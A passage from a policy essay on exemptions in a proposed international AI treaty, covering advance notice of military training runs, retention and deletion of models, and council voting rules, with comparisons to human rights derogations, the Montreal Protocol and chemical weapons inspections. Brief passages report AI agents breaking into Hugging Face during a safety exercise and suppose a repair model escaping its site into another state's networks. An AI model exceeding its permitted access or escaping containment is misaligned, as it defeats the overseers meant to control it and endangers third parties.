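China's procedural complaint has some merit, even though China has an obvious interest in delaying its rivals' submarines. Paragraph 14 doesn't provide for notice to other states, so they depend on what the IAEA and the submarine's owner choose to tell them. The AUKUS partners also have a point, since a rival that took part in each negotiation could drag it out for years. A model arrangement agreed in advance would give State B a say in the terms without letting it obstruct each run.

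Iran's claim about its uranium shows why a notice needs figures. Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports Iran's claim that it needs its enriched uranium, including uranium enriched to 60%, for nuclear-powered ships and submarines. The level of enrichment doesn't disprove this, because Australia's submarines will use even more highly enriched fuel. To check the claim, inspectors would have to compare the quantity of uranium with a reactor design, but Iran has kept them out of its enrichment sites since June 2025. The IAEA estimated the 60% stock at about 440 kilograms before the attacks that month, but nobody outside Iran can now confirm how much is left.

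### Notice before the run

State A should send its notice before the run, early enough for inspectors to visit the site and for other states to ask questions. A notice sent after training can help other states understand what happened, but by then State A has the model. Sixty days would probably be enough if the two sides have already calibrated their measurements. If State A wanted to start on 1 September, it would have to send its notice by 3 July, and it would finish the run on 8 October.

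Training takes weeks, so a short delay makes little difference even in an emergency, though defence ministries will ask for an exception. Seven days' notice would lengthen State A's wait for its model from 37 days to 44. A drafter could allow this shorter period for purpose (e), a particular attack, and require inspectors at the site from the first day.

The notice period should end when training begins, not when the run passes the civilian limit about a week later. If the treaty required notice only before the run passed the limit, State A could start training under ordinary approval for a smaller run and hide the run's purpose and full size until it gave notice. A run that starts under ordinary approval should have to stay within the civilian limit.

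If the ceiling falls every January, a state could also send a notice in December to secure the higher ceiling, then train the following spring. The treaty should apply the ceiling in force on the last planned day of training. If training runs past that day into a new year, the new year's lower ceiling should apply.

### Who receives it

Paragraph 14 requires notice only to the IAEA. Under human rights treaties and the UN Charter, notices also go to other governments, as they did under the London Naval Treaty's cruiser clause. An AI treaty should require notice to both inspectors and other governments, because State B needs to know that a run will take place, and inspectors need details that State A would never show State B.

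That division won't work with the MIRI draft as it stands, because the draft's technical body passes everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments. If State B were one of them, it would receive the fuller notice too. For an exempt run, the clause should let the technical body pass on only whether the run matches its notice and, if it doesn't, how it differs. The inspectors should also come from countries that neither State A nor State B objects to.

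### A sample notice for State A's run

The table shows both versions filled in for the run State A first asked for. The dates, test results and site number are invented.

| Field | Version for all parties | Fuller version for inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Invoking office | Foreign ministry of State A | The same, and the officer in charge at the site |
| Purpose | (b) Finding and repairing flaws in military networks | The networks and types of software concerned |
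| Reasons | The best permitted model finds 40% of planted flaws, and State A needs 80% | The test, its full results and records of recent intrusions |
| Training | At most 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Number format, expected utilisation and training code |
| Chips | 4,000 H100-equivalents | Serial numbers and how the chips are connected |
| Dates | 1 September to 8 October | Daily schedule, including planned stops |
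| Place | Declared site 3 | Address, floor plan, power supply and network links |
| Starting model | None | Network design and first parameters |
| Data | Public text and code, military code and settings, records of known flaws | Share of each kind, and a digital fingerprint of the whole |
| Finished model | Armed forces alone hold it, at site 3 | Number of copies, storage and list of people with access |

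State B can check some of this with arithmetic. Even at the optimistic speed used earlier, the declared chips could perform only about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, which is two and a half times the declared amount and slightly above a ceiling of 10^25. If State A declares more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP, State B can't be sure from the notice alone that the run stays under the ceiling and has to rely on the inspectors.

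If the treaty includes the conditions proposed for purpose (b) in the previous section, the technical body could reject this notice without visiting the site, because State A declared no public starting model and five times the training allowed for that purpose. State A could send a new notice with gpt-oss-120B as the starting model, 10^24 FLOP of training and a run of just over seven days. At the fastest realistic speed, the same chips could perform only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so State B could check for itself that the further training would stay far below the ceiling.

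### What a defence ministry would resist

State A's ministry would object most to giving reasons. An attacker who read that the best available model misses 60% of the flaws in a military network would learn that the network is weak. State A could instead test the model on software that its forces have retired but that resembles what they use now. Both versions could then include the results, and inspectors could repeat the test.

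The list of networks would also help an attacker choose targets. To judge whether the training fits its purpose, inspectors need to know only roughly how much code there is and what kind of systems it runs on, so the ministry could replace each network's name with a number and a size. In a later dispute, the ministry could be required to show that any numbered network existed.

The site is less sensitive than it looks, because a treaty like the MIRI draft already makes states declare all but the smallest clusters. The version sent to all parties can identify the site by its number in the register of declared clusters, so that a public notice doesn't give saboteurs an address. If State A fears that an enemy would attack just before the repairs, it could give all parties a two-week window for the start and tell only inspectors the exact day.

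The data are harder to check, because inspectors can't learn their contents from a fingerprint when State A sends the notice. The ministry could immediately show inspectors the public data, which make up nearly all the data in a run this size, and show them the military data after the repairs. Cryptographic proofs might eventually confirm claims about secret data without revealing the data, but the clause should work without such proofs.

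The amount of training should be the only field with no substitute. If State A gave a range or refused to give the amount, no one could compare the run with the ceiling, and the rest of the notice would be of little use.

### How much to publish

The IAEA's board meets in private, but much about the submarine programmes is public. The agency issues annual reports on Australia and Brazil, and Brazil has asked it to lift the restrictions on documents about its programme. A state that expects suspicion can benefit from openness, because it can later cite the public record of its cooperation as evidence.

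A notice sent to every member of a large treaty will probably leak, so the simplest rule is to publish the all-party version on the day it arrives and put anything too sensitive to publish in the inspectors' version. Publication also lets legislators and researchers in State A compare the notice with what they know of the state's budget and suppliers, which foreign inspectors may not think to do.

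The strongest argument against immediate publication is that it could start a race. If State A's newspapers announce a new military model, politicians in State B may demand one too. But State B's government would learn of the training run anyway, and secrecy would only keep State B's public from seeing how limited the run was.

### Emergency notices under human rights law

Human rights law has required notices of this kind for decades. Article 4 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets a state suspend some rights, which is called derogation, during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The state must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and must notify them again when the suspension ends. The Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the covenant, has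 asked for full information about the measures, a clear explanation of the reasons and copies of the relevant laws.

Many governments don't send notices. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a tracker run by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law counted emergency declarations in 112 countries, but only about two dozen states notified derogations under the covenant. Not all the others had to give notice, because some were not parties and others imposed only restrictions that the covenant allows in normal times, such as limits on movement to protect public health. Even so, the committee complained in April 2020 that several states had taken emergency measures that seriously affected rights without notifying anyone.

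An AI treaty can partly avoid this problem by using a measurable threshold. If a state conducts a training run above 10^24 FLOP without giving notice, it can't easily claim that no notice was required. A government can sincerely believe that a lockdown falls within the covenant's ordinary limits, because those limits aren't defined by a number.

The notices that states do file are often incomplete. *Emergency and Escape* (Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss, 2011) examined derogations from 1976 to 2007 and found a group of states that derogated year after year and often left out required information. The study argues that governments use derogations partly to reassure voters and courts at home that the suspension is lawful and temporary. This suggests that notices are more informative when people at home can use them against the government, which is another argument for publishing them.

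Uruguay's 1979 notice of derogation gave little detail. It described the emergency as "a matter of universal knowledge" and promised more information in a later report. Neither had arrived when the Human Rights Committee decided a complaint in 1981 (*Landinelli Silva v. Uruguay*). Uruguay had banned some former election candidates from politics for 15 years, and the committee found that it had given no facts to justify this. The committee also said that a state might keep the right to derogate even if it sends no formal notice.

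### Reports of self-defence

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence and requires states to report measures they take in self-defence to the Security Council "immediately". States report after they use force because a state under attack can't wait. In *Quantum of Silence* (2019), Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum collected more than 400 such communications from 1945 to 2018 and found that the Council usually did not respond.

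States had a stronger reason to report after 1986, when the International Court of Justice decided Nicaragua's case against the United States. The court said that the absence of a report could be one sign that a state did not itself believe it was acting in self-defence. Christine Gray's textbook *International Law and the Use of Force* describes more frequent reporting after the judgment. A fairly small legal risk seems to have led states to send more letters, but few letters contain enough facts to test the claim of self-defence.

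Some reports cover far more than the action that prompted them. On 7 October 2001, the United States reported its attacks in Afghanistan and added that it might need to act against other organisations and other states. A long report can also leave out basic facts about the action. In February 2022, Russia reported its invasion of Ukraine by forwarding the text of a long speech by President Putin, which gave many reasons but did not describe the size of the operation, its limits or when it would end.

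### Recognising a formula

Notices tend to become formulaic because vague ones are safer for the sender. A specific reason can turn out to be false, and it gives rivals something to dispute. If nobody rejects the first vague notice, the lawyers who write the next one will copy it.

State A could write that the run was "necessary to protect military networks against current and emerging threats", but that would be true of almost any army in any year. A reviewer can test for such generic reasons by changing the name of the state and the date. If the reasons still make sense, they do not explain this run. The 40% and 80% figures in the sample notice pass the test because they concern one model and one set of flaws, and an inspector could check whether they are correct.

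Repeated wording is a weaker sign. For many years, Peru has sent notices extending emergencies in particular provinces, usually suspending the same few rights. The wording hardly changes, but each notice gives the places and dates, so a reader can still see where the emergency is spreading or shrinking. Figures that never change should worry a reviewer more. If a state declares exactly the ceiling in every notice, or the same 40% success rate after two years of better models, somebody is probably copying the last form.

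The best protection is a report after the run. State A would have to say how much training it had done and whether the new model found 80% of the planted flaws. If the model found only 45%, State A's reasons were too optimistic, and State B could ask for better evidence next time. If State A never ran the test, repair was probably not the main purpose. A ministry could choose a low target it was sure to meet, but then it would find it harder to explain why it needed 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

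### Training without notice

Under the human rights covenant, a missing notice may leave the state's right intact, and under Article 51 it only counts as evidence. Neither rule would suit a training pause, because if State B discovered 4,000 chips running an undeclared model, State A could reply that the run was for network repair and that it had forgotten to give notice. Paragraph 14 is stricter, since normal inspection continues until the state has an arrangement. An AI treaty should likewise make notice a condition of the exemption.

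This strictness is dangerous because, under the MIRI draft, an unlawful run can justify sanctions and eventually an attack on the chips, and a clerical error should not lead to either. Before resorting to them, State B should have to ask the technical body whether it has received a notice, and State A should have to stop the run until the question is resolved. A short pause does little harm, because engineers can save a partly trained model and resume training later.

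> 1. A State Party shall send the notice in the Annex to all Parties and to the technical body at least 60 days before an exempt training run begins, or at least seven days before if the run is for purpose (e).
> 2. Within five days, the technical body shall confirm that the notice is complete or return it. The notice period begins on the day the technical body receives a complete notice.
> 3. A training run that begins without a complete notice is not exempt, whatever its purpose.
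> 4. If the run departs from its notice, the State Party shall stop it within 24 hours and may continue only after the technical body confirms that a corrected notice is complete.
> 5. Within 30 days after the run ends, the State Party shall report the training performed and the results of the test named in its reasons.

Paragraph 2 gives the technical body power over the form of the notice but not over the military need, much as paragraph 14 does for the IAEA. The body could send back a notice for lacking a test result, but not because it thought 80% was too ambitious. That question would be left to the later review of a disputed use.

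### Why an accident warning is different

After their summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel is part of a wider dialogue, with the first talks scheduled for November. The two countries have not published what would trigger a message. Treasury Secretary Bessent said future talks could address protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

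Experts interviewed by VOA suggested more specific triggers. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, thought one would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models have already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said both leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

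Using the same channel to announce military training runs might be efficient, but governments would have different motives for those messages. A government that reports an accident usually wants help or restraint from the other side. If an American AI agent were attacking a Chinese hospital, Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that nobody had ordered it. Both governments gain from the message, even if it embarrasses the sender. But a government that announces a planned run is claiming permission to do something its rival would rather prevent, so it has a motive to say as little as possible.

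The messages also need different rules. An accident warning should be short, fast and open to correction, because nobody has time to fill in ten fields while an agent is spreading through a network. A planned run leaves months to prepare a complete notice. If no warning arrives, the other side can't tell whether there was an accident, but anyone who finds a large exempt run without a notice has found a breach.

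A channel between two governments would also leave out the treaty's other members and its inspectors. If State A could meet its duty by phoning State B, the two might later disagree about what the caller said, and nobody else would have a record.

The channel would still be useful during an exempt run. If State A's repair model escaped its site in the third week and began entering State B's networks, State A should warn State B within hours and quote the reference number of its notice. State B would then know that a declared model was involved and where it came from. It might still suspect an attack, but inspectors at the site could confirm when the model escaped and whether State A had shut down the cluster.

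## Setting an end date for each exemption

State A's notice gives the first and last day of training, but State A will still have the model after that. A drafter therefore has to set three time limits:

- The run limit is the number of days that training may take.
- The permission limit is the last date on which the state may train under its notice.
- The retention limit is the date by which the state must give up the finished model.

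The time limit on permission matters when training starts late or stops halfway. Without one, State A could send a notice, wait two years, and start training during a crisis. The limit should be measured in calendar days, because if only training days counted, State A could pause repeatedly and spread its 37-day run over a year. Two weeks beyond the declared last day would probably be enough to allow for breakdowns.

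The retention limit matters most, because State A can run, copy or retrain the model for years after the other two limits have passed. It may need the model for much less time. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token for a model with 200 billion parameters. At 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, State A's cluster could process about 350 billion tokens a day, enough to read a billion lines of military code (10 billion tokens) in under an hour. Finding and repairing flaws takes many more tokens than reading, but even if it took a hundred times as many and the cluster ran at a tenth of that speed, State A would finish in about a month.

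### Why a time limit does not limit capability

Suppose the treaty gave every exempt run 180 days and set no other limit. State A's 4,000 chips could then perform:

1.6 × 10^18 FLOP a second × 180 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 25 times the level at which the MIRI draft bans training.

| Length of the run | Training at the planned speed | Multiple of the MIRI draft's ban level | Training at the fastest realistic speed |
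|---|---|---|---|
| 37 days | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 | 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 73 days | 10^25 FLOP | 10 | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 180 days | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 25 | 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 365 days | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 50 | 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP |

State A could also add chips. With 40,000 chips, it would finish the same 180 days of training in 18 days. A time limit therefore has to come with a ceiling on FLOP.

With a standard term of 180 days, State A's cluster would stay exempt for 143 days after its planned 37-day run ended. The run limit should therefore be based on the amount of training stated in the notice, with a small allowance for delays.

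### Deleting, sealing or supervising the model

When the retention limit expires, the treaty can require State A to delete the model, put it in sealed storage, or use it only under supervision.

Inspectors can partly verify that a model has been deleted. They can list every storage device at the site before training, check the model's digital fingerprint at the end, and watch staff erase and shred the devices. They also have to account for the partly trained copies that engineers save in case of a breakdown. If State A's engineers save one a day, they will have 37 by the end, and the last few will be nearly as capable as the finished model. The technical body may hold copies too, because the proposal by Scher and colleagues lets it request them during and after a monitored run.

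Inspectors cannot rule out an unlisted copy, because the 400-gigabyte model fits on a pocket-sized drive. A treaty could adapt Scher and colleagues' rule for chips, which counts a broken or surplus chip as working until the technical body certifies its destruction. State A could then not escape its duties by announcing that it had erased the model. But the certificate would cover only the listed copies of the model, whereas a chip is a single object, usually with a serial number. How far State B can trust a deletion depends on how closely inspectors watched the site from the first day of training.

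Deletion also doesn't stop State A from training the model again, because it still has the code and the data. Retraining it would take 37 days, or about a week for the narrower version that starts from a public model. Inspectors therefore have to keep monitoring the cluster after the model is deleted.

For sealed storage, State A would encrypt the model and lock the drives in a room with cameras and tamper-evident seals. Nuclear inspectors use both, and Scher and colleagues quote IAEA figures of more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 cameras. An inspector can confirm that nobody has broken the seal, but again cannot confirm that no other copy exists. If the technical body held half of the encryption key, State A could not use the sealed copy on its own. Sealing also preserves evidence. If State B later claims that State A trained the model to attack, reviewers can test the model, which they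 could not do after a deletion.

Under supervised use, State A would keep running the model at the declared site while inspectors monitored the chips, their power use and the data leaving the site. The inspectors could confirm that the declared model was running and how much computing it used, but they would need its records to learn what it was doing. State A could keep those records sealed until it had repaired the flaws described in them.

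| Method | What an inspector can confirm | What remains uncertain | Time State A needs to use the model again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Destruction of all listed copies | Unlisted copies | One to five weeks of new training |
| Sealed storage | An unbroken seal | Unlisted copies | Hours, if State A holds the whole key |
| Supervised use | The model, the chips and the amount of computing | Unlisted copies, and the purpose of each use until the records are open | None |

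Supervised use suits a repair model best because every software update can bring new flaws. It also gives State A less reason to hide a copy than an early deletion date would. Its main drawback is that inspectors have to stay for as long as the model runs. A treaty could combine all three methods by requiring a year of supervised use, then six months under seal in case of a dispute, and then deletion.

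### Who can extend an exemption

State A may want to keep the model for longer than a year. If the exemption expires automatically and nobody can renew it, other states know when it will end, but State A loses a working defence on that date even if attacks on its networks are increasing. If State A can renew the exemption itself, it can keep the model indefinitely by sending a letter at each end date. If only the other states can renew it, State A has to persuade them, and State B may refuse just because it is a rival. A government that expected a refusal would ask for a longer first term or hide a copy of the model.

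The MIRI draft has an expiry rule for emergency changes to the treaty's limits. Under Article III, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of cluster that states must declare, or the boundaries of banned research, if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, approves it unanimously.

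This rule lets the technical body act fast without giving it lasting power over the two governments, but it favours whichever government prefers the old limit. If the Director-General lowers the FLOP limit after a sudden advance in algorithms, a government that wants to train more can wait a month and refuse its approval to restore the old limit. The effect is reversed for a military exemption, because the old rule is the ban, so the exemption ends unless others want it to continue.

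Article III doesn't cover models trained during the thirty days. If the Director-General raised the limit and the council then refused to approve the change, State A's cluster could already have performed about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and State A would still have the resulting model. A temporary permission to train therefore also needs a limit on retaining the models trained under it.

### Methyl bromide under the Montreal Protocol

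The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored crops. Industrialised countries were supposed to stop using it in 2005, except for "critical uses".

A state that wanted such an exemption had to nominate a use and a quantity. Under criteria from 1997, it had to show that users had no technically and economically feasible substitute, that losing the gas would significantly disrupt a market, and that somebody was working on alternatives. A committee of specialists then examined the nomination for the protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel. In 2024, for example, the panel published an interim assessment, *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024), in May and another report in August. The parties made the final decision at their yearly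 meeting. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat lists a new decision on critical uses for every year from 2015 to 2024, each covering only one or two years of use.

The exemptions were very large at first. Down To Earth (2004) reported that in March 2004 the parties allowed industrialised countries over 12,500 tonnes for 2005, and later that year they allowed over 2,600 more, for a total of at least 15,100 tonnes. For 2006 they allowed over 11,700 tonnes and provisionally another 3,000, a drop of less than 3% if all of it was confirmed. In 2004, an observer could reasonably have called the phase-out a failure.

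Over the next twenty years, the critical uses nearly disappeared. The parties' 2024 decision, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, recognised "significant reductions" in many parties' nominations. The Secretariat's 2026 compliance document shows that only one party held a critical-use exemption for 2025 and that it had to account for how it used the exemption.

The parties also asked how much each country had stockpiled. Down To Earth reported that the exemptions for 2006 would take stockpiles into account, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat still asks states that nominate a use for exemption to report their stocks. The Congressional Research Service cites a September 2006 announcement that the American stockpile was shrinking. The stockpile was still declining in 2008, according to *Other Regulatory Information*, an archived page on the American rules.

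The same treaty contains an exemption without an end date. UNEP's *Methyl bromide* explains that the phase-out does not apply when states use the gas for quarantine, to stop pests from travelling with traded goods. States have to report that use, but they don't need to apply for the exemption or renew it. A separate allowance for emergencies is limited to 20 tonnes, less than 0.2% of the amount allowed for critical uses for 2005, so even a state that abused it could gain little.

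### National emergencies in the United States

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 was also meant to keep exceptional powers temporary. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that a president who declares an emergency must name the laws he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it, and Congress can end it earlier.

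Presidents have declared 91 emergencies under the Act, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). Its list shows at least 47 in force in June 2026. President Trump had renewed 44 of these in the previous twelve months, and the other three were in their first year. Twenty-four of the 47 were more than ten years old, including 12 that were more than twenty. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a total of 48 and points out that the Act's drafters did not expect presidents to routinely renew emergencies every year.

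President Carter declared the oldest emergency, which concerns Iran, on 14 November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2025) states that the emergency continues because relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and the two countries are still carrying out agreements from January 1981. A second emergency over Iran, from 1995, is also in force, and Trump renewed it in March 2026 (Federal Register (2026)).

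Some emergencies have outlasted their original measures. The Iraq emergency was declared in 2003 to protect the country's development fund. The Brennan Center notes that a 2014 order ended the emergency's substantive provisions but not the emergency itself, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. Presidents have also replaced old emergencies with new ones. An emergency declared in 2000 to protect Russian property linked to nuclear material expired in 2013, but a second one, declared in 2012, already protected the same property. Six declarations between 1983 and 2001 are titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", and the last is still in force.

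Even a missed deadline may change little. The Brennan Center found that the 1995 Iran emergency technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the president issued the renewal notice late. The emergency continued after the notice.

A sudden cause does not guarantee a short emergency either. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that only five declarations before 2019 did not rely on the main sanctions law, and that all five followed sudden events. The one issued after Hurricane Katrina ended within eight weeks, but one issued after the attacks of 11 September 2001 was still in force in 2026.

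Congress has rarely stopped a president from continuing an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majority to override him (The Preamble). The Brennan Center lists only one emergency that ended by congressional resolution, the Covid-19 emergency, in April 2023.

### Why one kind of exemption shrank and the other persisted

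The clearest difference is that a state needed the other parties' agreement to extend its methyl bromide exemption for another year, whereas an American president can renew an emergency alone. If the other parties did nothing, the state's exemption ended. An American emergency ends only if the president revokes it or lets it lapse, or if Congress passes a resolution to end it, which the president can veto. Presidents have a reason to renew, because most emergencies support sanctions that would end if the emergency lapsed, and renewal takes only a short notice. State A's government would have a similar motive, because its opponents at home would accuse it of weakening the country's defences if it let its exemption lapse.

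The methyl bromide exemptions were also granted as quantities, so the parties could approve part of a nomination and reduce the amount year by year, which is easier to accept than a refusal. An independent panel could check whether a substitute existed, while a president only has to conclude that a threat continues. The quarantine exemption applies to the same gas under the same treaty, but it needs no yearly decision and has no end date.

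It is less certain that the procedure caused the decline. Farmers found other ways to control pests, and nominations might have fallen under a weaker procedure too, though probably more slowly. But the requirement to look for alternatives gave governments a reason to fund research into them.

Exemptions are harder to end for a weapon programme than for a pesticide. A farmer needs to kill the pests in one field, so a substitute that does this ends the need for the pesticide. Armed forces compare themselves with a rival, so each improvement by State B gives State A a new reason to continue its programme. Agronomists can test a fumigant openly on strawberries, but State A's evidence is secret. Losing an exemption costs a grower money, whereas a government may prefer to leave the treaty if it believes its security is at stake.

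Farmers use up methyl bromide, so they need permission for each new supply. A state could train one model and keep using it without ever asking for permission again. A yearly vote on training would not affect that model. To have the effect that the yearly decisions had on methyl bromide, the vote has to cover continued use of the model.

The panel's search for substitutes does apply to State A's request. State A justified its run with a test in which the best permitted model found 40% of planted flaws, short of the 80% State A needed. Before any extension, inspectors could repeat the test with the best models then permitted. If those models found 75%, State A would have little reason to keep the exempt model. If they still found only 40%, and the exempt model was finding serious flaws every month, other states would have better grounds to agree to an extension.

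### Limits on repeated use

If State A needs a vote to keep its model but can train a new one just by sending another notice, it will avoid the vote by training a replacement every year. The American emergencies that took over from earlier ones show how easily this can happen. The treaty should therefore treat a second run for much the same purpose as an extension of the first. A state should also have to seal the old model once its replacement is working, so that it doesn't build up a collection. The clause could read:

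> 1. Exempt training shall stop no later than 14 days after the last day given in the notice, even if it is unfinished.
> 2. The State Party may use the resulting model for 12 months after training ends, at the declared site and under inspection. It shall then seal every copy, including partly trained copies.
> 3. Six months later, it shall destroy the sealed copies in front of inspectors, unless a review of the invocation is still under way. The model counts as existing until the technical body certifies its destruction.
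> 4. The other Parties may vote to extend the period of use by up to 12 months, at most twice. If they make no decision, the period ends.
> 5. A further exempt run for substantially the same purpose within 24 months after an earlier one requires a vote under paragraph 4 and counts as one of the two extensions. The State Party shall seal the earlier model when it starts using the new one.

If State A does the narrower run from 1 to 8 September, it could use the model until 8 September of the following year and would have to destroy it by the next March. With both extensions, it could use the model for a total of three years.

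State A will object that State B could block every extension. Whether it could depends partly on how many votes an extension needs, but a refusal would hurt State A less than it seems, because State A would already have had a year to repair its networks, and the repairs would remain after the model was destroyed. State B can't be certain that State A destroyed every copy. But State A could run a hidden copy only on chips that inspectors weren't watching, and a hidden cluster of 16 H100-equivalents would have 1/250 of the computing capacity of the declared one.

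## Referring a disputed use to a council of states

Suppose State A has sent a complete notice, but State B still thinks the repair model is a cover for something else. The technical body can't settle this, because it is only allowed to check that the notice is complete. A treaty can let State B take its objection to a council, where member states discuss the run and vote on it. How much this helps either state depends on what the council is allowed to decide and what happens when its members disagree.

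### What a council can decide

The strongest power a treaty can give a council is to authorise each exempt run beforehand, so State A would need to win a vote before it could train. A weaker power is to stop a run that a state has already notified. State A could then train unless State B found enough supporters to stop it.

A stop order is much more useful before training begins than afterwards. By day 20 of the run State A first requested, its cluster would have performed about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly three times the civilian limit. If the council stopped the run that day, State A would still have a partly trained model, so the order should also require the state to seal every copy.

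A council can also order an inspection, which may establish the facts without deciding whether the run is lawful, or it can just discuss the matter. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, and the other state has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the Director-General can form a group of experts to examine the evidence and report the facts. After that, the doubting state can call a special session of the Council, which may recommend a remedy. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state can take the matter to a special session of all members.

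State A would finish its 37-day run before those 60 days ended. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. Discussion alone would not stop State A, but State A would have to answer questions from governments whose votes it may need later to keep the model.

### Why the default matters

If the council decides by consensus, any member can block a decision. The same opinions among members can therefore produce opposite results, depending on whether the council must approve a run or stop it. State B can block a run that needs approval, but if the run continues unless the council stops it, State A can protect its run by refusing to agree.

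Other majorities have the same effect to a lesser degree. If a council has n members and a motion needs q votes, the number of members who can defeat it by withholding their votes is:

n − q + 1

In a council of 15, a motion that needs consensus fails if one member refuses, and a motion that needs three quarters (12 votes) fails if four do. With 13 voters and a simple majority, seven votes pass a motion and seven defeat it, so the default outcome matters only if some members abstain.

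Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each veto the other's training above the limits. But the two-member Executive Council also needs consensus to order a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If State A held one of the two seats, it could block an inspection of itself or a finding that it had broken the treaty.

State B could still act alone under Article XII, because the council reviews any sabotage or attack only afterwards. State B could then veto a finding against itself. A deadlock would leave states to settle the dispute through sanctions and, in the worst case, force. If neither State A nor State B had a seat, the United States and China would decide, and each could protect a friendly state.

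### A vote on State A's request

Suppose a council has fifteen members: States A and B, four allies of each, and five uncommitted states. State A first asks to train a new model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Four of the uncommitted states oppose the request because the result would be a general-purpose model. State A then asks for the narrower run, which adds 10^24 FLOP of training to a public model, and four of the uncommitted states support it. The table shows who wins under each rule. In the two-member council, States A and B take the American and Chinese seats.

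| Voting rule | New model, 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Narrower run, 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Two members, and both must approve | State B, by veto | State B, by veto |
| Fifteen members, nine votes needed to approve, vetoes for A and B | State B, with only 6 votes in favour | State B, by veto against 9 votes in favour |
| The same council, nine votes needed to stop | State A, by veto against 9 votes to stop | State A, with only 6 votes to stop |
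| A and B may not vote, and a majority of the other 13 decides | State B, by 8 to 5 | State A, by 8 to 5 |
| The run proceeds unless three quarters of the fifteen object | State A, with 9 of the 12 objections needed | State A, with 6 objections |

State A gains from narrowing its request only if the states in the dispute have no vote. Under each of the other rules, State A is certain either to win or to lose, however reasonable its request is.

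Under the three-quarters rule, State B would have only ten votes even if all five uncommitted states voted with it, and would still need two of State A's allies. That makes the rule too weak for stopping a training run, but it suits inspections, which do less harm if they are unnecessary.

### Challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this rule for challenge inspections. Any member may demand one at any place in another member's territory, whether or not the other state has declared the site. Article IX and the verification annex, reproduced in FAS's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, set out the steps:

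1. The requesting state writes to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It describes the site and the suspected violation, and supplies the information behind its suspicion.
2. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete and starts preparing the inspection.
3. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and three quarters of all its members must agree. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state takes part in the decision.
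4. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its point of entry. No inspector may be a national of either state.
5. The inspected state takes the team to the edge of the site within 36 hours of its arrival in the country. The team then watches the exits.
6. The inspected state must let the team in within 108 hours of its arrival, but may negotiate how much it sees.
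7. The final report goes to all members. The Council considers whether anyone broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right. If it did, the Council considers making it pay some of the cost.

The Council has 41 members, so it takes 31 votes to stop an inspection. If both disputants have seats, only 39 members can vote, and nine of them can let the inspection go ahead by not voting against it, even if they don't agree with the accusation. Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the convention's, but theirs go ahead only if there is consensus, whereas the convention's go ahead unless the Council votes to stop them.

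An AI treaty should copy the voting rule, but not the rules on access. The inspected state can have five days or more between notification and entry. Chemicals may leave traces that inspectors can still sample after that time, but State A could use those days to end its training run and erase the records. The convention also lets a state log off its computers to protect secrets, but inspectors under an AI treaty would need to examine those computers. It also bars inspectors from searching people or private cars leaving the site, so someone could carry out a copy of the model. The MIRI draft is better on these points because it requires access within 24 hours and allows searches of everyone who leaves.

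### Why no state has asked for one

As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have preferred missions arranged case by case, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but never used the procedure against it.

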